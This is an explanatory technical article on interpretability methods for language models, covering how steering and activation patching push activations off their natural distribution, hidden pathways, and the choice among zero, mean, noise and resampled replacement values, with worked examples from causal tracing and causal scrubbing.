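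Requiring an activation to match a natural one exactly is too strict for language models. In steering, an experimenter adds a vector to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, with probability 1, no prompt produces the resulting activation. Prompts are sequences of tokens, so they can be listed, and their activations are separate points in a continuous space. Shifting one of these points by a vector almost never lands on another. This holds for random vectors and for the vectors researchers commonly use, which are differences between the average activations on two sets of prompts. An experimenter could choose a vector that exactly matches another prompt's activation at one token, but the two runs would almost surely differ at the next token.

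The theorems concern exact equality and do not account for the rounding that some models apply to their activations. A steered activation could still be so close to a natural one that later layers compute nearly the same outputs from both. Researchers therefore usually measure how far an intervention moves the model from its natural states.

### Combining two natural activations

Grant and colleagues prove that patching individual coordinates will leave the natural distribution for most shapes that the distribution could have. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and the activations for one class fill a disc of radius r around a centre c. Take two natural points on the edge of the disc:

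source = c + (r, 0)

target = c + (0, r).

A patch that takes the first coordinate from the source and the second from the target gives c + (r, r). This point's distance from the centre is √(r² + r²) = r√2, or about 1.41r, so it lies outside the disc. The opposite patch, with the first coordinate from the target and the second from the source, gives the centre, c.

More generally, if the source is c + (u₁, u₂) and the target is c + (v₁, v₂), the patched point is c + (u₁, v₂), which is outside the disc when u₁² + v₂² > r². Most patches are less extreme than the one above. If natural activations are spread evenly over the disc, about 9.5% of random patches land outside it.

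If patching never leads outside the shape, the shape must contain every combination of values that the coordinates can take individually. We can build any such combination by starting from a natural activation with the desired first value, patching in the second value from a natural activation that has it, then the third, and so on. Since each patch stays inside the shape, the final combination must also be natural.

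This condition fails if there is any restriction on which coordinate values can occur together, for example if the first coordinate is high only when the second is high. Among convex shapes, which have no dents or gaps, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet it. Some non-convex shapes also meet it, such as the four corners of a square whose sides are parallel to the axes.

### Divergence in three common methods

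Grant and colleagues also measured divergence in real language models, using three methods:

- **Mean-difference patching** adds the difference between the average activations in two conditions. They repeated an earlier experiment of this kind on Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, with 100 contexts and four token positions.
- **Sparse autoencoders** are separate networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few learned features and then convert it back. The conversion is not exact, so the result can differ from the original even if nobody edits a feature. They compared 2,000 reconstructed activations from layer 25 of the same Llama model with natural ones.
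- **Distributed alignment search** trains a rotation of the activation space so that patching along the new directions produces the answers that a hypothesis predicts. They used 1,000 patched activations from an existing experiment on a model with 7 billion parameters.

The earth mover's distance between two sets of activations is the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger between intervened and natural activations than between two sets of natural activations, which served as the baseline.

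These interventions are fairly mild compared with some published experiments, which Grant and colleagues note multiply the value of a feature by up to 15. Moving activations in a straight line can also make them unnatural if natural activations lie along a curve. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found that straight-line steering produced less natural outputs than steering along a curve fitted to the activations, on questions such as "What is four days after Monday?"

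### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Divergence alone does not make an experiment misleading. Later layers may ignore the unnatural part of the activation. If h is an activation, W is the matrix of weights that multiplies it and v is a change for which Wv = 0, then

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh.

The null-space of W is the set of all changes to the activations that leave the output the same. In the network that adds three digits, the output is h₁ + h₂, so adding 100 to h₁ and subtracting 100 from h₂ is a null-space change. On the prompt "1 2 3", this changes the two activations from 3 and 3 to 103 and −97. No prompt produces either value, but the output is still 6.

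Grant and colleagues extend the idea from a single matrix to everything the network computes after the intervention. Suppose later layers use only the sign of an activation z, which is normally around 1 on some inputs and around 5 on others. Patching a 1 into a run where z would have been 5 can create a combination of activations that never occurs naturally, but the output doesn't change because the sign is the same. They consider such cases harmless to many claims about what a network does.

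They call divergence pernicious when it changes the network's behaviour by a route the network does not normally use. A hidden pathway is a unit, direction or group of components that is inactive on natural activations in a given context but becomes active under an intervention and influences behaviour. Makelov and colleagues had constructed such a case in 2023 for patches along a single direction.

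In Grant and colleagues' own example, four activations h₁ to h₄ feed into three units. Each unit is a ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

score = u₁ + u₂ + u₃.

The network chooses class A if the score is above zero and class B otherwise. Each class has two natural states, which average to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for class A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for class B. To turn B into A, the experimenter adds the difference between the averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

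| State (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄) | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| A, case 2: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, case 1: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, case 2: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, case 1, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| B, case 2, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |

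The patch changes the answer from B to A in both cases, so a researcher who looked only at the answers would count two successes. In case 2, the answer comes from u₁, which a natural class A state also uses. In case 1, it comes entirely from u₃, which is zero in all four natural states. The patch switches u₃ on by giving h₄ a negative value that no natural state has. The success in case 1 is therefore no evidence of how the network normally recognises class A.

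To check that divergence caused the effect, Grant and colleagues project the patched state onto the nearest mixture of natural class A states, which returns the answer to B. This check cannot distinguish the two cases, because both patched states have the same nearest mixture, the class A average. That average happens to score exactly 0, and it is the only mixture of the two class A states that the network assigns to B. The projection therefore also undoes the patch in case 2, which relied on a unit that the network normally uses. Comparing which units are active, as in the table, distinguishes the cases, and Grant and colleagues also suggest this safeguard.

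### A change that appears only in another context

An intervention can also seem to work as intended and still alter how the network responds elsewhere. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change. To illustrate it, they add a third class, C, and a number v that represents the context. The scores for the three classes are

A = u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃

B = 0.25

C = u₃ + v − 1,

and the network chooses the highest, with ties going to the earlier letter.

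The patched state from case 1 has u₃ = 0.5, so A and B both score 0.25 and the network chooses A. C scores v − 0.5, which exceeds 0.25 once v is above 0.75. Grant and colleagues write that v would not naturally lead to C below a value of 1. At v = 1, however, C's natural score is only 0, and it still has to beat the constant 0.25 for B. The printed weights give these thresholds:

| State | Network chooses C when v exceeds |
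|---|---|
| A, case 1 | 1.25 |
| A, case 2 | 1.5 |
| B, either case | 1.25 |
| B, case 1, patched | 0.75 |
| B, case 2, patched | 1.25 |

When v is between 0.75 and 1.25, the network therefore chooses C only because of the patch in case 1. This interval is twice as wide as the one Grant and colleagues give, which runs from 0.75 to 1. An experimenter who tested the patch only with v at 0 would see the expected change from B to A and could not know that the same patch gives C when v is 1. The patch in case 2 leaves u₃ at zero and does not move the threshold.

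Ruling out dormant changes would require testing every context, which is infeasible for a language model. Grant and colleagues recommend testing interventions in several contexts and reporting any divergence outside the null-space. They also train interventions with a penalty for straying from natural activations. This reduces divergence, but a hidden pathway may still be active.

### Looking for hidden pathways in language models

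A four-number network cannot show how common hidden pathways are in practice. Researchers mostly assume that their patches do not activate any. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, call this assumption "pathway exclusivity". They picked ten interpretability papers by hand and found that none had a section dedicated to the assumptions behind its causal claims, though six discussed some of them.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested the assumption by adding hidden pathways to four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways did nothing on any benchmark prompt but could become active when an intervention pushed later activations beyond their usual range. Liu and Chen switched the pathways off and repeated an intervention to see whether its success had depended on them. They used two tasks, choosing "he" or "she" after a prompt such as "The king from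 Paris said that" and choosing a singular or plural verb.

The distance between an intervened activation and its nearest natural neighbour was a poor guide to whether an intervention was misleading. On the pronoun task, interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to produce activations closer to natural ones than those that succeeded through the model's own mechanism. Liu and Chen suggest that small changes were enough to change the decision through the planted pathways, while success through the model's own mechanism often required larger ones. If so, a researcher who kept only the interventions with the smallest shifts could get more misleading results.

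Distributed alignment search was especially likely to use the planted pathways, because it trains its patches to produce a particular answer by any route that works. On the pronoun task, when the pathways pushed individual units out of their usual range, 81 to 100% of the method's successes relied mainly on them. With the same kinds of pathway, the figure was at most 7% on the verb task in GPT-2, where the model's own signal was stronger.

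Liu and Chen then looked for hidden pathways in the unmodified models. They reran each intervention while keeping every later unit within its range from ordinary runs with the same answer. If this reduced the model's preference for that answer by more than the preference's typical size on normal prompts, they counted the intervention as relying on out-of-range activity. For ordinary patching, mean-difference patching and unrestricted alignment search, at most 0.8% of successful interventions met this criterion in any model and task.

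This is reassuring only about hidden pathways that push individual units outside their usual range. In the models with planted pathways, the same test caught 80 to 94% of misleading successes of that kind, but at most 2.6% when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. Patching coordinates can produce such combinations, as the disc shows. The test also covered only multilayer perceptron units at the final token, so it would have missed pathways through attention heads or other positions.

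Liu and Chen also found suspicious cases in the unmodified Qwen model. When they barred alignment search from the directions most likely to carry the model's own signal, about 30% of its remaining successes on the verb task relied on out-of-range activations. They call these cases candidates because nobody knows the true mechanism in an unmodified model and because limiting one layer can cause later layers to compensate.

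*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a simpler check on Gemma 3, an open model from Google. Steering, patching and noising barely changed the direction of activations, with a cosine similarity to the originals above 0.99 (1 means identical directions). The activations' lengths were 0.91 to 1.10 times the original, similar to the variation between ordinary prompts. Patching one token position restored 24.3% of the model's stated confidence. Patching the next position moved the activation about as far but restored none, so the size of the shift cannot explain the difference.

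Direction and length are coarse measures, and the misleading patch in the four-number network would pass checks on both. In case 1, the patched state has a cosine similarity of 0.76 to the original, which is higher than the maximum of 0.71 between any two natural states. It is 1.32 times as long as the original, and some natural states are 1.41 times as long as others.

### What an off-distribution experiment can show

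Grant and colleagues stress that whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim a researcher wants to support. Adding 100 to h₁ and subtracting 100 from h₂ in the adding network is harmless if the claim is about the output. But if the claim is about how much h₁ contributes to the output, the researcher would measure 103 instead of 3. They conclude that no list of harmless divergences can hold for every claim.

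They give another example in which a patch inserts a value from a real run:

y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.5h₃ + 0.5h₄.

The sign of y determines the answer. On natural inputs, h₁ and h₂ are always equal, so they cancel out in y. One input produces the state (1, 1, 1, 1), so y = 1. Another produces (3, 3, −1, −1), so y = −1. Patching only h₂ from the second run into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and y = −1, so the model outputs the second input's answer.

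Raising h₂ by one always lowers y by one, so a researcher could correctly conclude that h₂ affects the output. But h₂ does not carry the information behind the network's decision, because on natural inputs h₃ and h₄ alone determine the answer. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practical models. Still, the example shows that a patch can be misleading even when the inserted value is natural and the network gives the predicted answer.

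Off-distribution experiments are easier to defend when the claim is about what a mechanism can do. Liu and Chen accept that unusual computation may not matter if a researcher claims only that changing certain directions is enough to control the model's behaviour. A developer who plans to steer a model in use will routinely put it into unnatural states, so they need to know how it behaves in those states.

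Researchers sometimes choose an unnatural value on purpose. Setting h₃ to 1,000 in the adding network showed that the output does not depend on h₃, and using a value that no prompt produces made the test more demanding. Grant and colleagues likewise accept that a researcher may intervene in a supposed null-space to confirm that it has no effect.

Results from unnatural states can also apply to normal ones if the later computation works the same way in both. In the network that checks for two 1s, the output is h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 for any values of h₁ and h₂, so setting h₁ to 1.34 correctly measures how strongly the output depends on h₁ in the normal range. In the four-number network, the units switch on and off, so an effect measured in one region may not hold in another. The case 1 patch shows that u₃ can produce the answer A, but not that the network ever uses it to do so.

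Mishra and colleagues make the same distinction for steering. If adding a vector changes a model's behaviour, someone with access to the model's activations can control that behaviour, but this does not show that an ordinary prompt could make the model perform the same computation.

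## Replacement values: zero, noise, mean and resampled activations

An experimenter who ablates a component has to replace its output with some other value, because later layers take that output as input. Researchers mostly use zeros, the component's average output, its output on another prompt, or its output on a copy of the same prompt with random noise added. The same component can look essential with one of these values and irrelevant with another.

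### What each value removes and leaves

Let y(x) be the component's output on prompt x, and let f(x, y) be the model's output on x when the experimenter sets the component's output to y. Without an intervention, the model's output is f(x, y(x)). Let X′ be a prompt drawn at random from a reference set that the experimenter chooses, and let E be the average over that set.

| Ablation | Value inserted | What it removes | What it leaves | Reference set |
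|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | the whole output | nothing | none |
| Mean | E[y(X′)] | differences between prompts | whatever the prompts in the set have in common | prompts to average over |
| Resampling | y(X′) | information specific to x | a normal output, with information about X′ | prompts to draw from |
| Noise | y(x + ε) | some of the information about x | the rest, in distorted form | none, but a sample of text sets the noise level |

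In the last row, ε is random numbers added to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens as they enter the network. Some experimenters add noise to the component's output instead, which gives y(x) + ε.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference between zero and mean ablation by splitting an attention head's output into its average over the reference set and a deviation that depends on the prompt. Mean ablation removes only the deviation, while zero ablation removes both. Suppose a component outputs 9, 10 or 11 depending on the prompt, with an average of 10. Mean ablation changes its output by at most 1, but zero ablation changes it by about 10. If later layers rely on a constant of about 10, zero ablation can do great damage even though the component carries little information about the prompt.

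Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call an ablation total if the inserted value is independent of the current prompt, x. Zeros, means and randomly drawn activations all qualify. Adding noise is a partial ablation because the noisy value still depends on x. Counterfactual ablation, their term for inserting an activation from an altered version of x, is also partial. For example, if one name is changed in a Mary-and-John sentence, the activation still reflects the store and the drink. Counterfactual ablation is the noising described earlier, and many researchers count it as resampling.

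### The average activation and the average effect

Experimenters usually repeat resampling with many donor prompts and average the results. McGrath and colleagues stress that this differs from mean ablation. Mean ablation averages the activations and then runs the model once, whereas repeated resampling runs the model on each activation and then averages the effects:

mean ablation = f(x, E[y])

averaged resampling = E[f(x, y)].

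Mean ablation and averaged resampling give the same result if the later computation is linear in y. If f(x, y) = a + b · y, where a and b may depend on the prompt but not on y, both give a + b · E[y]. If f(x, y) = y², the averaged resampling result is larger by the variance of y.

Different replacement values can give completely different results. For example, a component might output +1 on half of all prompts and −1 on the other half, while later layers use only its absolute value, so the model's output is always 1.

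| Ablation | Value inserted | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1 or −1 | 1 |
| Resampling | +1 or −1 | 1 |
| Mean | 0 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Noise added to the component, standard deviation 3 | anything | about 2.5 on average |

Resampling does not change the output, which correctly indicates that later layers ignore the sign, the only thing the component conveys about the prompt. Mean ablation changes the output from 1 to 0 because it inserts a value the component never produces. This correctly indicates that the output depends on the size of the component's activation, but a researcher could easily mistake it for evidence that the component carries information the model uses.

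Resampling can also have the larger effect. Suppose a head adds 4 to the logit of whichever of two names is correct, and the rest of the model contributes equally to both names' logits. On a prompt whose answer is "Mary", the logit difference is 4.

| Value inserted | Added to "Mary" | Added to "John" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The head's own output | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Output on a prompt whose answer is "John" | 0 | 4 | −4 |
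| Mean over equally many prompts of each kind | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Replacing the head's activation with the one from the donor prompt has twice the effect of replacing it with the mean. The fall from 4 to 0 comes from losing the head's information about the answer, and the further fall to −4 comes from receiving information about the wrong answer. Li and Janson call these effects deletion and spoofing. A reply in the forum thread *Would you ever really want mean ablation except as a cheaper approximation* describes spoofing as a bias towards one particular corrupted output.

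If the experimenter draws many donors from a balanced set, half of the runs give 4 and half give −4. The average is 0, the same as under mean ablation, because the head's effect on the logits is linear here. But the average can take many runs to settle. McGrath and colleagues used 15 donor prompts for each ablation and still found that resampling was noisy. With 15 donors, the average in this example would have a standard error of about 1.

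The agreement can also depend on what the experimenter measures. Suppose the rest of the model adds 2 to the logit difference in favour of the correct name. The total is then 6 or −2 under resampling, which averages to 2, and always 2 under mean ablation. But the correct name has the higher logit in only half of the resampled runs and in all of the mean-ablated ones. Between the two names, the probability of the correct one averages 56% under resampling and is 88% under mean ablation. These measures differ because the steps from logits to probabilities and from logits to a chosen answer are nonlinear, even when everything before them is linear.

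The reference set matters just as much. If "Mary" is the answer to every prompt in the set, both methods insert the 4 already there, and the head appears to do nothing. If "Mary" is the answer to three quarters of them, the mean adds 3 to "Mary" and 1 to "John", so half of the head's effect remains on prompts whose answer is "Mary". If a donor prompt's answer is a third name, it adds 4 to that name, and the difference between "Mary" and "John" becomes 0 instead of −4.

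### Causal tracing

Noise became a common tool through Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They wanted to find out where GPT-2 XL, a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. Their method, causal tracing, needs three runs:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle", and save its activations.
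2. Run it again with Gaussian noise added to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved activation at one layer and token. Measure how much the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

This is denoising with a noisy prompt instead of a second sentence. It suits large collections of facts because nobody has to write a matching sentence for each one.

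Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that the model knew, using ten noise samples for each. The noise reduced the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points on average. At the same token, restoring the outputs of the multilayer perceptrons raised it by up to 6.6 points, while restoring the attention outputs raised it by 1.6. Meng and colleagues proposed that multilayer perceptrons in the middle layers recall a fact while the model processes the last token of its subject.

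The comparison between perceptrons and attention relies on restoring ten neighbouring layers at once, because restoring the output of either in a single layer generally had a negligible effect. The results also depend on how strong the noise is. When Meng and colleagues reduced it to one standard deviation, the model's answers changed too little for them to trace anything. They obtained smaller but usable effects with uniform noise and with Gaussian noise that matched the mean and covariance of real embeddings.

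Even with the stronger noise, the subject can probably still be identified from the embeddings. GPT-2 XL represents each token as 1,600 numbers. If these vary independently with standard deviation σ, the embeddings of two tokens are typically about √(2 × 1,600)σ ≈ 57σ apart. Noise of 3σ on each number moves an embedding only about 3σ along the line that joins it to another token's embedding. A program that compared the noisy vector with every token's embedding could therefore usually identify the original token. The model was not trained on such noisy vectors, which may be why the noise disrupts its answers. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can recover the correct answer by itself.

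### Noise compared with swapped words

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested whether causal tracing gives the same results when the corrupted prompt is an ordinary sentence. For factual recall, they assembled 145 pairs of prompts with the same number of tokens, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". They corrupted each prompt either with Meng and colleagues' noise or by swapping in the other subject, then restored the MLP outputs at the subject's last token.

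Noise produced the clear peak in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL that Meng and colleagues had reported, while swapping subjects produced a barely visible one. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many neighbouring layers were restored together. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, swapping the numbers instead gave the sharper peak, by a factor of up to four. On multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed.

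Zhang and Nanda also looked for important attention heads in GPT-2 small. On 500 Mary-and-John prompts, they corrupted the second mention of the repeated name, either with noise or by replacing it with the other name. They then restored each of the 144 heads in turn and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. In another task, the model had to continue a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year, and the swap replaced "45" with "01". The table gives the number of heads they list for each method.

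| Task and measure | Detected with both | Only with swapping | Only with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, logit difference | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Mary and John, probability | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Mary and John, first two names corrupted, logit difference | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Later year, logit difference | 3 | 2 | 5 |

In the name task, noise and swapping identified almost the same heads when Zhang and Nanda measured logit differences. The choice of which names to corrupt mattered more. Corrupting the repeated name missed most of the three heads that copy the correct name to the output, while corrupting the first two names detected all three. In the year task, Zhang and Nanda call the sets of heads found by noise and swapping mostly disjoint. This slightly overstates the logit difference results, in which three heads appear in both sets. Swapping detected five heads by this measure, four of which earlier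 researchers had also found using more sophisticated methods. Noise detected two of those four.

On normal prompts, one head in the first layer links the second mention of a name to the first, which helps the model detect the repetition. In a test that used noise and measured probability, restoring this head's activation appeared to harm the model. The noise had largely destroyed the head's usual attention pattern, so its effect in the noisy run was a poor guide to its normal role.

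Zhang and Nanda found similar damage in later layers. On clean prompts, the copying heads direct 58% of their attention to the correct name. After a swap, the pattern is the same with the two names exchanged. After noise, the heads direct 26% to one name and 21% to the other. When Zhang and Nanda restored the heads that normally guide the copying heads, the whole logit difference returned after a swap (a recovery of 1.04), but only about half returned after noise (0.49). They consider this tentative evidence that noise disrupts the mechanism itself as well as removing information, but they do not claim that earlier noise-based results are false.

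### What researchers insert now

Heimersheim and Nanda wrote in 2024 that noise had become uncommon, but some researchers still use it to locate facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies Meng and colleagues' recipe, including the factor of three, to models that generate text by filling in masked tokens.

Zero ablation remains common. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) credits Michel and colleagues with introducing it for attention heads in 2019, and describes mean ablation as a later way to reduce unusual activations. *Thinking Sparks!* still uses zeros in its main experiments because practical versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another.

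Zeroing a head is easy to get wrong because a transformer combines the outputs of all heads in a layer through a matrix. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) points out that zeroing some of the numbers after this step removes a little of every head instead of all of one. When heads in GPT-2 small were zeroed correctly, before this step, the five that mattered most on one set of copying prompts also had a larger effect on new prompts than randomly chosen heads.

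Many researchers now use one replacement value for their main results and check those results with another. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses zeros and repeats the main experiments with means over corrupted prompts. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), on adapting models to languages with little training data, inserts means from the source language and treats zero ablation as a harsher check.

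The choice of replacement value sometimes makes little difference. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports ablating five heads in Llama 3.1 8B that mattered for mathematical word problems. The score fell by 40.6 points with zeros and 36.3 with means, a gap smaller than the variation between test samples. In other cases a finding depends on the choice. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits had a small advantage on the range of inputs they were extracted from. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resampling and in none under mean ablation, and it vanished under zero ablation.

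Li and Janson compared several methods of ablating single components on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small. With each method, they ranked attention heads and multilayer perceptrons by how much ablating each one changed the model's predictions. The rankings from mean ablation and random resampling both had a correlation of about 0.83 with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, compared with 0.59 for zero ablation.

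Benchmarks have to fix the replacement values so that results are comparable. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, takes them from fixed altered versions of every prompt, called counterfactual inputs, because a component then receives only values that it takes on real prompts. To test circuits on the name task, it uses a version in which a third person gives the object, so no name is repeated. For arithmetic, it replaces both numbers, turning "The sum of 27 and 64 is" into "The sum of 42 and 29 is". Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the altered prompt largely defines the task. For example, if it replaces a name with a random one, the test measures how the model chooses the correct name over a random one.

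They score a circuit by setting everything outside it to its value on the altered prompt and checking how closely the circuit's behaviour matches the full model's, averaged over circuits of different sizes. A score of 0 is best. When they searched for circuits with a fast approximation to activation patching, counterfactual activations usually gave better scores than means:

| Model and task | Search with counterfactual activations | Search with means |
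|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple-choice questions about colours | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Mueller and colleagues expected this, because the test itself inserts counterfactual activations. They also trained a model to contain a known circuit, so they could check directly whether a method found the right connections. On this check, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, the same search scored 0.78 with mean activations and 0.73 with counterfactual ones.

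## The dispute over resampling and mean ablation

Researchers disagree about which replacement value to trust. The AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research made the main case for resampling in *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022). Its researchers wanted to test whole explanations of a behaviour, including what each important component does and which components are irrelevant, so they needed a way to remove information without letting a false explanation pass too easily.

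### How causal scrubbing works

Any explanation of a network implies that some activations are interchangeable. If later layers use a component only to detect whether a number is greater than 3, its activation for 7 should work as well as its activation for 4. Causal scrubbing swaps activations that are interchangeable under an explanation and checks whether the model still performs as well.

Suppose a model receives three digits and must output whether at least one of the first two is greater than 3. A researcher tests the hypothesis that component A checks the first digit, component B checks the second, and component C is irrelevant.

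1. Draw a reference input, such as 7 2 5, for which the correct answer is "yes".
2. For A, draw a donor input whose first digit is also greater than 3, such as 4 9 1, and save A's activation on it.
3. For B, draw a donor whose second digit is also 3 or less, such as 8 0 6, and save B's activation.
4. For C, draw any input at all.
5. Compute the model's output from the three saved activations, and score it against the correct answer for 7 2 5.
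6. Repeat this for many reference inputs and average the loss.

If the explanation is right, the swaps change nothing. But suppose the model answers "yes" whenever the first two digits add up to more than 7. It correctly answers "yes" to 7 2 5 because 7 + 2 = 9. The saved activations stand for 4 and 0, which add up to 4, so the scrubbed model answers "no" and the loss rises.

In a deeper network, the researcher applies the same rule to the inputs of A and B, then to their inputs, and so on back to the network's input. A component that feeds several later ones may need a different donor for each, so the researcher must treat every path through the network separately. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. This often makes the full method impractical for testing circuits, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics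 Are Not Robust*.

Redwood's researchers report the result as the share of the loss recovered:

loss recovered = (random − scrubbed) / (random − original).

Here "random" is the model's loss after shuffling the correct answers among the inputs. If the loss is 1 originally, 5 after shuffling and 2 after scrubbing, the explanation recovers 75%. Like the normalised recovery in activation patching, this figure can be below 0% or above 100%.

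*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* reports tests on small programs whose workings are known. One program adds four digits in a fixed order, starting with the first two. The correct explanation gave a loss of 0, compared with 68.2 for shuffled answers. The paper also tests explanations for all 24 orders in which the program might have added the digits. Swapping the first two digits did not raise the loss, since their sum is the same either way. For the other explanations, the loss was higher when they got more of the intermediate sums wrong.

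### Three objections to zeros and means

Step 4 could have used a zero or a mean for component C. An appendix to *Causal Scrubbing* gives three reasons against this.

One objection to zero and mean ablation is that they take the model off-distribution in an unprincipled way. If a component's activations lie along a curve, for example, their mean can fall in a region that contains none of them. Resampling avoids this by inserting a value that the component does produce.

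The whole state can still be unnatural, because values from two real runs can form a combination that no input produces. Li and Janson argue that this is almost unavoidable. A neuron's value can usually be worked out almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, so changing one neuron alone nearly always creates a state the model would not enter. Redwood's researchers partly allow for this by drawing all the irrelevant inputs to a given component from the same donor by default, to keep some of the usual correlations among the inserted activations. Drawing each input from its own donor tests a more specific hypothesis, because it permits more swaps.

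Their second objection is that an unnatural value can change measured performance in either direction. They imagine a model that estimates a number and gives a higher answer whenever some irrelevant component is at its mean. Say the mean adds 1 to the answer and the true value is 10. On prompts where the model normally answers 12, mean ablation increases the error from 2 to 3, so the component seems useful. On prompts where it normally answers 8, the error falls from 2 to 1, so the component seems harmful. Training didn't correct this behavior because the component was never at its mean during training.

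The third objection is that mean ablation removes variation the network may depend on. Redwood's researchers imagine a network trained with dropout, which sets random components to zero so that the network learns to manage without them. This network normally relies on components M1 and M2, but M3 takes over when M2 is zero. If M2's mean is zero, both zero and mean ablation activate M3, so M2 appears irrelevant. Resampling gives M2 a wrong value rather than zero, so M3 stays inactive and performance falls.

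Li and Janson draw nearly the opposite lesson from dropout. They regard zero ablation as an accurate measure of how much a component's information matters if the network has learned to treat zero as a sign that the component is missing. Redwood's researchers ask whether the network uses M2 in normal operation, and it does, while Li and Janson ask how well the network could perform without M2, and it performs almost as well as before.

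### Losing information and receiving false information

Critics of resampling object that a donor prompt pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer. Li and Janson give an extreme case in which a model has two possible inputs and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. Without that component's information, a sensible model would give each answer a probability of 50%. But if an experimenter inserts the component's activation from the other input, the model becomes certain of the wrong answer.

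They measure the damage by the KL divergence, which is zero when the ablated model gives the same probabilities as the original and grows as the two sets of probabilities differ more. An undecided model has a loss of ln 2, about 0.69, and the model that is certain of the wrong answer has an infinite loss.

The head that adds 4 to the logit of the correct name is a less extreme example. Counting only the two names, the original model gives the correct one a probability of 98%. Mean ablation over a balanced set of prompts lowers this to 50%, a loss of 0.60. Under resampling, half of the donors have the same answer and cause no loss, while the other half swap the two names' probabilities and cause a loss of 3.86. The average loss is 1.93, more than three times the loss under mean ablation.

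Drawing more donors does not close this gap, because the experimenter computes the loss for each run before averaging, and a confident mistake adds far more to the loss than an undecided answer does.

This objection matters most when researchers compare effect sizes and less when they test whether a component is irrelevant, which is what Redwood's researchers wanted to do. A false value can affect the output only if later layers use it, so if resampling changes the output, the component was not irrelevant. The size of the change is weaker evidence of how much useful information the component normally provides.

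Another argument for mean ablation is that it preserves whatever the prompts in a task have in common, while zero ablation removes it. Someone studying how a model completes Python functions, for example, may not want the circuit to include every component that detects that the text is Python. Resampling from the same prompts also preserves this shared information, so the argument favours mean ablation over zero ablation more than over resampling.

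### False explanations that pass

Causal scrubbing can also accept a wrong explanation. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* gives an example in which the task is to output 1 if two binary digits differ and 0 if they are the same. The model returns the first digit, which is right half of the time. The false explanation is that it returns the second. Scrubbing therefore keeps the second digit and draws the first at random, so the model outputs a random digit. This is also right half of the time, so the average loss is unchanged.

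This model was already no better than chance, but a second example shows that the problem is more general. Each input is a list of numbers ending in 1 or −1. The model should add up all the numbers, but its answer is always 2 too high. The false explanation is that the model ignores the last number. The table shows what happens when scrubbing replaces that number with one from a random donor.

| Last number | Donor's last number | Share of cases | Error |
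|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 25% | 4 |
| same as donor's | same | 50% | 2 |

The average error is still 2, so the false explanation recovers 100% of the loss. The scrubbed model does better on some inputs and worse on others, and these differences cancel out in the average.

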